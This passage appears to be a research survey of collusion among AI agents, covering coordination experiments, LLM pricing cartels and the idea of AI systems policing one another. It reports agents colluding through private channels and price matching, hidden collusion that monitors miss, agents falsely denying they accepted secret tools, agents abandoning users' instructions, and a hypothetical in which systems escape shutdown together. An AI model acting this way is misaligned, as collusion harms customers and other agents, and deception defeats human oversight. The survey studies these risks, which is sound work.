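If C recognizes the lie, coalition advantage drops to 0, even though A and B still have the tasks they wanted and C earns 3 instead of 8. The measure takes the others' choices as given, so it doesn't capture the harm to a victim who chooses the best remaining option. If the best plan is the baseline, the definition from Foxabbott and colleagues would cover this case, because A and B gain and C loses.

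Neither regret nor coalition advantage can show whether agents plotted together. A and B might have chosen their tasks without knowing how good C was at reviewing, and C might have overlooked the cleanup. The scores would then be the same as if C had believed the lie. Colosseum therefore also uses a language model judge to read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

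### What happened when agents got a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues used three kinds of task: assigning software tickets to engineers, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. In the main experiment, they gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which all the agents shared one public channel. They tested 19 models on ten versions of the problem each, and did not tell the two agents to collude or hint that they should.

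Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but any increase counted, however small, and about half the models would have shown one by chance if the private channel had no effect. The average increase across all the models was 0.31 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not establish that the channel generally helped the pair. A longer test of GPT-4.1-mini found a gain of 2.18 points, though the researchers chose that model because its gain had looked large earlier. Larger models tended to show less of this behaviour than smaller ones.

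The judge's scores rose reliably, by 0.51 points on average, but the judge may have been reacting partly to ordinary teamwork. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models whose scores rose, and in a published log its agents compare what the same review would cost each of them. One says the other should take it, at a cost of 1.12 instead of 1.75, and waits to hear what the rest of the team prefers, as the task required. The scoring instructions said to give 3 points for clear coordination "consistent with collusion", which could also describe a lot of honest planning.

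Telling the pair to maximise its own joint reward raised coalition advantage in 15 of the 19 models and the judge's score by at least a point in 15. Instructions to collude therefore had a much clearer effect than privacy alone.

Some agents, including pairs that ran Kimi K2, planned in their messages to collude but then often picked tasks that did not help them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". The Kimi agents did no better when they could choose their tasks first, and they passed over better options that were still available. Their failure seems to have come from poor coordination, which more capable models might overcome.

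The reverse case is hidden collusion, in which a coalition gains but its messages look innocent. Without instructions to collude, 11 models showed a higher coalition advantage, but the judge's score rose by a point or more in only 2. Some of those gains may be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that the judge missed real collusion. Rose and colleagues report a clearer mismatch in another test environment, where agents explicitly mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

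The hospital experiments show why the choice of measure matters. Some coalitions were told to benefit themselves without lowering the joint score. If they succeed, regret does not rise, but some other department must lose what they gain. Other coalitions were told to damage the whole system even if they harmed themselves. This damage produces regret but does not meet the definition from Foxabbott and colleagues, which requires every colluder to gain. Both kinds of coalition were most effective when they included the agent that controlled the supplies.

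A monitor also relies on a definition of collusion, even if it is unstated. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel and report suspicious messages to the whole group. This cut the coalition advantage of agents told to collude from 3.80 to 0.42. But they told the monitor to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not the messages discussed effects on others, so it would also flag the harmless message about the posters.

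The experiments have other limits. A private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more room to talk, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects of the two. Most teams also consisted of copies of one model, and the tasks were short.

### Agents that accept an unfair advantage

Colosseum gave agents the private channel. Zeng and Rudzicz studied whether agents would choose to have one. They offered agents in four-player games either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the pair. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. Agents could refuse without penalty. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, who could also refuse.

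Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. Because both partners had to agree, a model that refused could also block other agents' plans. GPT-4.1 often admitted that the advantage was unfair and accepted it to help itself win. It accepted the hints every time, but it nearly always chose Claude as its partner, so only 3 per cent of its offers led to an alliance.

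Both refusals depended on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz used a neutral description that left out the unfairness but still mentioned that access was private and exclusive, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent. They then tested four newer models, making 50 offers for each figure below.

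| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Hints, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

These models were generally more reluctant to accept a tool described as unfair, but someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to describe it that way. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers when the instructions mentioned an outside evaluator, including one who could not see its decision.

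Agents' own accounts were unreliable too. The researchers asked agents that had accepted a tool under neutral wording to report publicly whether they had accepted it. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it when the observer could see only its report, the two GPT models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting fair tools, so its denials don't show that it thought it had done something wrong.

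Zeng and Rudzicz let only four small models continue playing with the tools. One game was Liar's Bar, in which players lay cards face down, make a claim about them and risk a challenge from the next player. Players with a secret channel agreed not to challenge their partners. Their rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 97.6 to 30.7 per cent, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points a game. The other players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06. Compared with games without the tool, some players gained and others lost, which meets the conditions for weak collusion.

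It is less clear whether the agents did anything forbidden. The original offer presented the tool as coming from the game's designer, who normally decides what the rules allow. When the researchers removed that detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100 to 52 per cent, and the small Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100 to 0. Some models may therefore have treated the offer as permission. They were also playing competitive games, one of which rewards bluffing, and might be more careful in a real workplace. The study shows that most of these models will accept a secret advantage over other players, but it provides less evidence about whether they would defy a principal to get one.

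### Four hard cases

The definitions mostly agree about agents that secretly rob an outsider, but they disagree about less obvious cases.

| Case | Unwanted and harmful | Secret and harmful | Members gain and another player loses | Joint goal suffers | Agent leaves its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers match prices without a word | Yes, if the public's wishes count | Disputed | Only if customers are players | No joint goal | No |
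| Agents agree a truce against their instructions | Depends on the comparison | No | No | No joint goal | Yes |
| Agents share answers in an individual test | Yes | Only if they hide it | Only if the grading is competitive | Depends on the goal | Yes |
| Agents jointly and openly refuse a harmful order | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if they persuaded one another |

Sellers' agents can keep prices high by responding to each other's prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) cites experiments in which simple learning programs and commercial language models both came to collude on price. The sellers' owners may welcome this arrangement, so it is unwanted only if the wishes of customers or the public count. Hammond and colleagues evidently think they do, since they treat the German petrol stations as a case of collusion. Whether the arrangement is secret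 depends on what "secret" means, because everyone can see the prices but no message records the plan. It clearly counts as collusion under the definition in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion*, because the sellers earn more than they would under competition and customers do worse.

In Anthropic's codebase experiment, the three agents that used a tournament to choose one language abandoned two users' instructions after dealing with one another. This is collusion if the term only requires agents to leave their assigned roles. However, they acted openly and all three took part, so there was no other player to victimize. The two users were worse off than if their own agents had won, but probably no worse off than if the sabotage had continued. The agents exceeded their authority, but grouping them with cartels would be misleading.

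Suppose three agents would score 6, 6 and 8 out of 10 in a test meant to measure each one separately. The two weaker agents share answers and score 9 each. If only the top score wins a prize, they gain at the third agent's expense. If all that matters is reaching a pass mark, the third agent loses nothing, but the examiner is still misled. The total score rises from 20 to 26, so Colosseum's method would find no regret if the joint goal were the total score. It can detect the problem only if the goal is an accurate measurement of each agent.

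Finally, suppose a company orders three agents to delete safety complaints from its records. They discuss the order, all refuse, and tell the company why. If carrying out the order is the joint goal, their refusal produces as much regret as sabotage would. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, the refusal isn't collusion, which is more sensible, because the agents harm nobody outside the group. They do thwart the company, but if that counted as harm, all unwanted cooperation would be harmful and the requirement of harm would add nothing.

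The company still has some reason to worry, since agents that can agree to refuse a bad order could also agree to refuse a good one. It matters a great deal that they refused openly, because the company can then explain the order, withdraw it or replace the agents. If the agents had only pretended to delete the complaints, the company could not have corrected a mistaken refusal.

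## Collusion between agents that should compete

Keeping prices high is the best-studied form of collusion between AI systems because researchers can measure the overcharge. In a simulated market, they can calculate the price that competition would produce and subtract it from the price the sellers' agents charge.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) uses a market that appears in many of these studies. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. The competitive price, from which neither seller would gain by moving alone, is about 1.47. It is above cost because some customers prefer one of the products and will pay a little more for it. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With three sellers, the two prices are about 1.37 and 2.00. The paper measures collusion by profit:

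score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. The score doesn't depend on what the agents wrote or intended, but it can't be used to tell why their profits are high.

### When a cartel holds

Suppose three sellers offer identical goods at the same cost, and customers always buy from the cheapest. At the cartel price, each seller earns 40 per round, for a total of 120. A seller that charges slightly less wins every customer and earns almost 120 in that round. The others then permanently cut their prices to cost, so nobody earns anything in later rounds.

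Let δ be the weight a seller puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's. It plays the same role as the chance of meeting again in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Staying in the cartel is worth 40 + 40δ + 40δ² + …, or 40/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 120. The cartel holds if 40/(1 − δ) is at least 120, so δ must be at least two thirds.

With *n* sellers and a total profit of Π, each seller compares (Π/*n*)/(1 − δ) from colluding with Π from undercutting, and the condition for collusion becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Two sellers need a weight of at least one half, and eight need at least seven eighths. Each additional seller reduces everyone's share of the cartel's profit, but the reward for undercutting stays the same.

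This derivation assumes any seller can serve the whole market, everyone sees all prices after each round, demand never changes, and nobody knows which round will be last. Slower detection makes a cartel harder to sustain. If the others took two rounds to notice, the undercutter would earn 120 twice, and three sellers would need a weight of about 0.82.

If the products differ, an undercutter does not win every customer, and sellers still earn something after the cartel collapses. The weight must then be at least (*u* − *c*)/(*u* − *w*), where *u* is the profit from undercutting, *c* the profit in the cartel and *w* the profit once everyone competes. For the database sale, this is (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4, as before.

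Impatience is unlikely to stop sellers from colluding if they change their prices often. A firm that values next year's profit 10 per cent less than this year's values tomorrow's at about 0.9997 of today's. By the formula alone, thousands of such firms could sustain a cartel. In practice, they would struggle to settle on a price or to spot who had undercut it. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the theory shows which outcomes can last but does not predict which one a particular set of agents will reach, so experiments are needed to find out.

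### From trial and error to language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could come to charge high prices without exchanging messages. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and updates its estimate of each one's long-run profit. They learned to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several rounds. Sceptics replied that such programs need long and costly training, often hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, and that competitors could easily exploit them.

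Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also an AI system, and the agents could not send each other messages.

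Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher under the first, with total profits close to a monopolist's. A firm could choose either wording without thinking about collusion.

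To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup (the gap between the monopoly price and cost). Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Avoiding a price war was therefore one reason the agents kept prices high, but these effects are too small to explain the whole overcharge.

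The agents' actual retaliation was also much milder than the permanent price war in the derivation. With the first set of instructions, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of about 1 cent in the agent's next price, and the response was even smaller with the second set. The agents may have expected worse retaliation than they would have faced.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, or 22 per cent above the competitive price, and the average profit gives a score of 0.43. The original finding was therefore not specific to GPT-4.

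### What later experiments changed

Most early experiments used two identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ or there are more of them. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Patient agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and short-sighted agents over a short one.

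| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
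| Five patient agents | 3% |

The cartel condition predicts a fall from three sellers to five, although a seller with a long horizon should have been patient enough to meet the condition in every case. The agents took longer to converge as their number grew, which suggests that settling on a price was the harder problem. The high figure for three sellers does not necessarily mean that their cartel was stronger than the cartel of two, because three sellers have more room to overcharge. In the market described at the start, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers and 46 per cent above with three.

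The results on patience need not contradict those of Fish and colleagues, who told GPT-4 agents that profit received sooner is always better and saw no fall in prices. They did not tell the agents how much better, and a seller can prefer earlier profit and still give the next round's profit a weight of 0.99. Keppo and colleagues varied the period over which agents should maximise profit, which is closer to what the theory describes.

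Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model or its instructions. The firms in their tests sold identical products, so competition should push prices down to about cost. They first tested seven conventional learning programs, and 25 of the 28 possible pairings ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds.

They then tried language models in two arrangements. In the first, the model saw the full record of prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high. In the second, the model saw only a summary of its own results and set a probability for each possible price, which it updated every 25 or 50 rounds. Two of those agents moved close to the competitive price.

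To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differing products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices the most. The size of these effects is uncertain, because each version had only five runs and the results varied widely.

Keppo and colleagues also found less collusion when one agent had less data on its rival's prices. A regulator could therefore restrict the exchange of data between firms, but it cannot hide shop prices from sellers' agents without also hiding them from customers.

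In one run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent pushed prices up just by matching its rival's price. The rival was a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. From the third round on, the agent charged the same price as the program, so the two split the customers. The program therefore kept making sales and raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed.

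Neves and Bussmann (*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, 2026) ran a two-seller market in English and in Portuguese and found that the language influenced the outcome. A company therefore cannot assume that a pricing agent that competed in one test will compete in every setting.

### When the sellers can talk

Agents settle on a price much more easily when they can talk to each other. In a pricing game Anthropic ran in 2026, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent warned the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

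When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but identical prices alone do not establish it. Competing sellers with equal costs would also converge on one price, though it would be close to wholesale. Anthropic does not report the matched price, so others cannot calculate the overcharge. The written price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

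Agents can also collude in auctions. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found that sellers tended to collude more when they could talk directly to one another. Their tendency to collude also depended on the model, oversight, and urgent messages from authority figures.

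*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a similar simulation with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel. Some sellers agreed on minimum prices, and others took turns winning the best trades. OpenAI's o3 model read the records and rated how illegal the agents' conduct appeared. It gave at least 7 out of 10 in 75 per cent of Grok 4's games, 51 per cent of o3's own, 36 per cent of Claude Opus 4's and 19 per cent of Grok 3 Beta's.

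These percentages are less informative than a measured overcharge. The judge sometimes gave 9 points when a seller and a buyer had agreed with each other on a bid and an ask. In one case, the seller asked for 40, the buyer bid 64, and the trade went through at the midpoint of 52. This may break an auction's rules by shutting out rivals, but outside an auction it would be ordinary bargaining. The instructions also described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks, so an agent might reasonably conclude that it was not responsible for legality.

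Fish and colleagues ran an auction in which two agents that could not communicate bid for an item worth the same to both. Competition should have driven the bids up to the item's full value and left no profit. The wording of the instructions mattered, as it had in shops. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below the item's value, and each kept an average profit of 11.5 per cent of that value, compared with only 0.6 per cent when they were told that higher bids win more often.

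The effect of supervision depends on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of supervision in a market with two sellers: logging prices, asking the agent to revise a price, and vetoing it. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while GPT-5.4 mini charged more than the competitive price under all three.

### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing a market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents did this in Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. The agents could produce several goods. According to Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, each specialised in different products and charged prices well above the competitive level, and the division lasted for hundreds of rounds without direct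 communication.

To see why this pays, suppose two firms can each make two products at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity on sale.

| | Price | Profit per firm from both products |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete in both products | 40 | 1,800 |
| Each firm makes only one product | 55 | 2,025 |

If the firms compete, each makes 30 units of each product. If they divide the market, each makes 45 units of its own product and none of the other. Customers then pay 55 instead of 40 and get fewer goods.

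Each firm could still cheat by also making 22.5 units of the other's product, which would earn it an extra 506 before the other reacted. Under the general form of the cartel condition, the arrangement holds only if each firm values profit in the next round at least about 0.69 times as much as profit in this one. Dividing the market therefore depends on future profits, as price fixing does, but it is easier to monitor because any sale of the other firm's product breaks the arrangement.

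Firms can specialise without colluding. A firm that can make a product more cheaply may take over that market through ordinary competition, so a researcher has to compare prices with those expected under competition, given the firms' costs. *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to reproduce the market-division result and compares a written ban on collusion with enforced sanctions.

### Many sellers, one pricing model

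Prices can also rise without fear of retaliation if competing sellers take advice from the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that follow one model's recommendation to charge either a high or a low price. The provider periodically retrains the model on the sellers' results, so that it recommends whichever price has earned more. For example, the profits might be as follows, with the first seller's listed first.

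| | Second seller charges high | Second seller charges low |
|---|---|---|
| First seller charges high | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| First seller charges low | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A seller that chose its price independently and cared only about the current round would always charge the low price. But if both sellers always get the same recommendation, the records contain only rounds in which both charged the high price and earned 3, or both charged the low price and earned 2. High prices then look better, so retraining makes the model recommend them more often.

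Suppose the model recommends each price half the time, and the two sellers get the same recommendation in 90 per cent of rounds. A high price earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.85 on average, and a low price earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.15. If the recommendations agree in only half the rounds, a high price earns 2.25 and a low price 2.75. With these profits, a high price earns more than a low one whenever the recommendations agree more than two thirds of the time.

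Cao and Hu's full model has a similar threshold for how faithfully each recommendation reflects the AI model's preference. Below the threshold, prices always become competitive in the long run, while above it they can settle at either a competitive or a high level, depending on the AI model's initial preference. If every recommendation reflects the preference perfectly, prices end up high unless the AI model started with no preference for high prices.

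Firms often reduce a model's randomness to get consistent answers, and this moves them towards the high-price outcome. Infrequent retraining can have the same effect, because each round then uses more data, so chance is less likely to push the model back to low prices.

The weakest assumption is that the model is trained to recommend whatever price earned its users the most. Cao and Hu note that several AI companies train on users' conversations, but that is not the same as training for this goal. Real sellers may also ignore the model's advice or face competitors that use other models. In the revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu conclude that more varied providers, more randomness and sellers who follow advice less often all make the market more competitive.

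The pricing experiments do not test this feedback loop. Fish and colleagues, for example, excluded their agents' queries from the models' training data. Agents that share a model do not necessarily cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which cut their rewards.

### From simulated sellers to real ones

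The experiments are realistic in telling agents to make money, since a firm that hands pricing to an agent will probably do the same. They also show that agents can collude without being asked to. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude if it helped set prices, and it answered no. A well-meaning merchant might believe that answer and still end up overcharging customers.

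In other respects, the simulations make collusion easier than in many real markets, because they have few sellers, no new competitors and unusually clear information about prices. Fish and colleagues found that the pattern persisted when they added random changes in demand, but they did not test a market as varied as a large online shop. Real deployments may also involve people. Bichler and colleagues describe a vendor's design in which an agent prepares price changes for a human operator to approve.

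Firms also choose their own agents, and a cooperative agent can earn less than a rival that undercuts it. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. Competition could therefore favour agents that undercut. This would limit the overcharge but might not end it, because two agents with those instructions still charged about 1.69, well above the competitive price of 1.47.

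According to Fish and colleagues, companies already using generative AI in pricing include Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. But Keppo and colleagues say these deployments are too recent to have produced much public data. Most field evidence so far concerns pricing software in general. Fish and colleagues cite research finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though better estimates of what each customer will pay, rather than collusion, could explain this. The German petrol study points more specifically to collusion, because margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software.

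Enforcement has also focused on software and shared data. In March 2024, US competition authorities warned in a case about hotel prices that algorithms can facilitate illegal collusion even without an explicit agreement. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software to landlords, targeted information sharing between competitors. Neither case involved language-model agents forming a cartel on their own.

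Prosecutors have nevertheless begun to address that possibility. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Proving a violation may still be difficult because, as Ghaemi notes, competition law traditionally focuses on intent and an agreement. The price floors in Anthropic's private channel would give a prosecutor a written agreement, but agents that raise prices by watching one another, or by following the same model's advice, might leave no such record.

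## The argument that many AI systems can police one another

When sellers' AI agents raise prices without a written agreement, a human investigator may find nothing to act on. Other misconduct may be over before anyone looks. Some people therefore want AI systems to watch one another. The engineer Eric Drexler recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish this idea around 1990.

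### Drexler's conditions against collusion

People who cannot tell whether a much more capable AI system is giving them honest advice could have other such systems look for faults in the advice. A common objection is that the systems would collude to deceive people. Drexler (2019) replied in *Reframing Superintelligence* that collusion depends on conditions that designers can control.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | What designers can do |
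|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Ask several different systems for answers |
| A plot that works even if some refuse | A plot that fails if anyone refuses | Add critics, any of which can expose a false answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Have some systems propose answers and others find faults |
| Free communication | Few, controlled channels | Decide which systems may exchange messages |
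| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and little visibility | Use models that remember nothing from one question to the next |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No such shared knowledge | Train each system only on what its task requires |

Drexler argues that designers would want most of these features anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics also improve answers. Single decisions matter because, by the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a system that will never again deal with the systems it colludes with loses no future cooperation by betraying them.

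Having many AI systems makes collusion harder mainly when a single refusal can stop it. If each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, a plot that needs all of three systems has a 73 per cent chance of going ahead, while one that needs all of twenty has a 12 per cent chance. If the plotters need only a few allies, a larger group may help them by giving them more candidates.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler also divides up the work of a large project. Competing models propose and criticise plans, and people choose one with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems check budgets, milestones and legal compliance, and report to people. No single system therefore needs the knowledge or authority to do the whole job.

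### Brin's case for rivals with names

David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, reached a similar conclusion from history in his WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). He argues that only accountability has ever restrained powerful people, and that it works by setting them against one another in markets, science, elections and courts. For instance, a lawyer who cheats faces another lawyer with the skill to notice. Brin expects AI systems will soon be too fast for people to follow, so he wants other AI systems to catch and denounce the ones that cheat.

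AI systems can police one another only if they are separate individuals that others can identify. Brin proposes that every advanced AI system keep a "soul kernel", a small part of itself stored in a particular piece of hardware, though the system could still do most of its work elsewhere. Customers and rival systems could query the kernel to confirm which system they were dealing with. A less capable system would need a system with a kernel to vouch for it. This would help prevent an agent from cheating, disappearing and returning under a new name.

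Brin would give memory, processing power or other resources to systems that expose misconduct. People and AI systems would refuse to do business with any system that lacked a verified identity. He expects such refusals to spread faster than regulators could act. But he deliberately leaves open what the courts for these systems would look like, and he admits that he doesn't know whether the plan would work.

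Drexler and Brin both rely on rivalry between AI systems. Drexler prefers systems that know little about one another and keep no shared history, whereas Brin's systems have lasting names and reputations and study one another closely. Those features make it possible to punish a cheat later, but also to reward an accomplice. Repeated, visible contact of this kind helped the sellers in the pricing experiments keep prices high.

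### Five premises

Mutual policing can replace most human refereeing only if five things are true:

- Independence: the systems do not all fail in the same cases.
- Recognition: they can tell a violation from acceptable conduct.
- Willingness: they report the violations they find.
- Sanction: they can stop or punish the offender.
- Accountability: the systems that do the policing answer to someone.

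The argument can fail if one premise is weak, even when the others are strong. Suppose some system is in a position to notice 90 per cent of violations, recognises 90 per cent of those, reports 90 per cent of the ones it recognises, and imposes a sanction for 90 per cent of the ones it reports. Only about 66 per cent of violations then lead to a sanction. Brin counts on rewards and refusals to trade to provide willingness and sanctions. Independence, recognition and accountability depend more on how the systems work, and researchers have begun to test them.

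### Independence and correlated failure

Suppose three AI checkers inspect the same transactions, and each misses 10 per cent of violations. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of violations (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. The main attraction of having several checkers is that mediocre ones can be very reliable together.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a kind of fraud absent from their shared training data. All three then miss the same 5 per cent of violations, and each independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the rest. The share of violations that all three miss is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5 per cent, which is fifty times the rate for independent checkers.

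| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | almost never | 5.0% |

Adding more checkers cannot bring the share of violations missed below 5 per cent, because it does not remove the shared cause. Even if only one miss in a hundred has a shared cause, three checkers together miss about 0.2 per cent of violations, twice as many as they would if they were fully independent.

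These figures assume that what the checkers can detect has no bearing on which violations occur. An offender that discovers the shared blind spot can commit all its violations there and escape every time. An offender that runs on the same model as the checkers may not need to look for the blind spot, because the flaw that keeps them from recognising a violation may also keep it from recognising that its conduct is wrong. A company can estimate the danger by planting known violations and counting how many escape all the checkers. Out of 1,000 planted violations, about one should escape if the three checkers are independent, and about fifty if half of their misses have a shared cause.

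Anthropic has found that agents built on the same model can make very similar choices. Some agents chose the same name for a software branch, and several in a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create an impressive project, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

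Such similarity can also cause harm directly. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all tried to get their jobs in by sending requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but because they all did it, they blocked the system for everyone.

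None of these experiments measured whether agents overlook the same violations, so they don't give the shared fraction needed for the calculation above. But they do show that it is unsafe to assume copies of one model are fully independent. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would. Using models from several companies should help, though these models learn from much of the same text.

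Both Drexler and Brin anticipated the need for variety. Brin's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* calls for a diversity of types, designs and minds that interact under fair competition. But companies have reasons to run many copies of the best available model instead. This is simpler than maintaining several different models, and a weaker model added for variety will miss more violations by itself.

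### Recognising a violation

An AI system that polices others has to decide which of them to believe. In the experiment with four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, Anthropic compared each model with two simple strategies, one that trusted every report equally and one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it often enough to identify it as the liar. Newer models came closer to the second strategy in all four scenarios.

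Two honest scouts could contradict the liar only because their reports covered some of the same facts as the liar's. If each policing system watches a different part of a market, nobody else may be able to check its report. Designers therefore have to assign more than one system to watch some parts of the market.

AI systems that police one another also need to take evidence seriously when only one of them has it. Anthropic tested whether groups of four agents could pool facts that each held privately. Over 400 episodes, only the Mythos 5 groups did better than a coin toss, while the other models' groups did worse than guessing after discussion. A single agent with all the facts rarely erred, so the groups' errors came from how they shared and weighed the evidence.

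Human groups make the same mistake. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and a person who knows something else may never mention it or may give way once the rest agree. In a group of AI systems that police one another, the system that stays silent or gives way could be the only one that saw the violation.

The two experiments call for opposite adjustments. A more sceptical group will believe fewer lies, but may also dismiss an honest witness whom nobody can corroborate. Anthropic notes that human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness. Anthropic concludes that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this without prompting.

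This is a reason not to let a majority decide whether to look into a report when AI systems police one another. One report could be enough to open an investigation, while a penalty would require stronger proof. This would also satisfy Drexler's condition that a single refusal should ruin a plot. The drawback is false alarms. If each of twenty systems wrongly accuses someone in 2 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, there will be at least one false accusation in about a third of cases.

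To recognise a violation, a system also needs some idea of what counts as one. Brin sees an advantage in not having to define bad behaviour in advance, since the systems could keep adjusting their standards with advice from people. But rewarding systems for reporting one another would then encourage them to report whatever people were likely to disapprove of. For example, a seller's agent could profit by reporting a rival's unusual but legitimate discount.

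### Objections to Drexler's conditions

Some AI safety researchers doubt that any arrangement would keep highly capable systems from colluding. The systems could all see that they would do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, and they might find a way to collude that the designers had not foreseen. Different goals would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose two systems each want sole control of something worth 100 to them, and people may switch both off. Each can expect 50 on average if they escape together and toss a coin for control, but gets 0 if people switch them off.

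The coin toss loses its appeal only if the systems' goals are exactly opposed. If each system values its rival's victory at −100, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, no better than being switched off. Current training methods do not let designers set a model's goals that precisely. People could instead offer each system something worth 60 to report the other. This works only if the system cares about the reward and believes that people will keep their promise after it has made the report. People therefore face their own version of the commitment problem.

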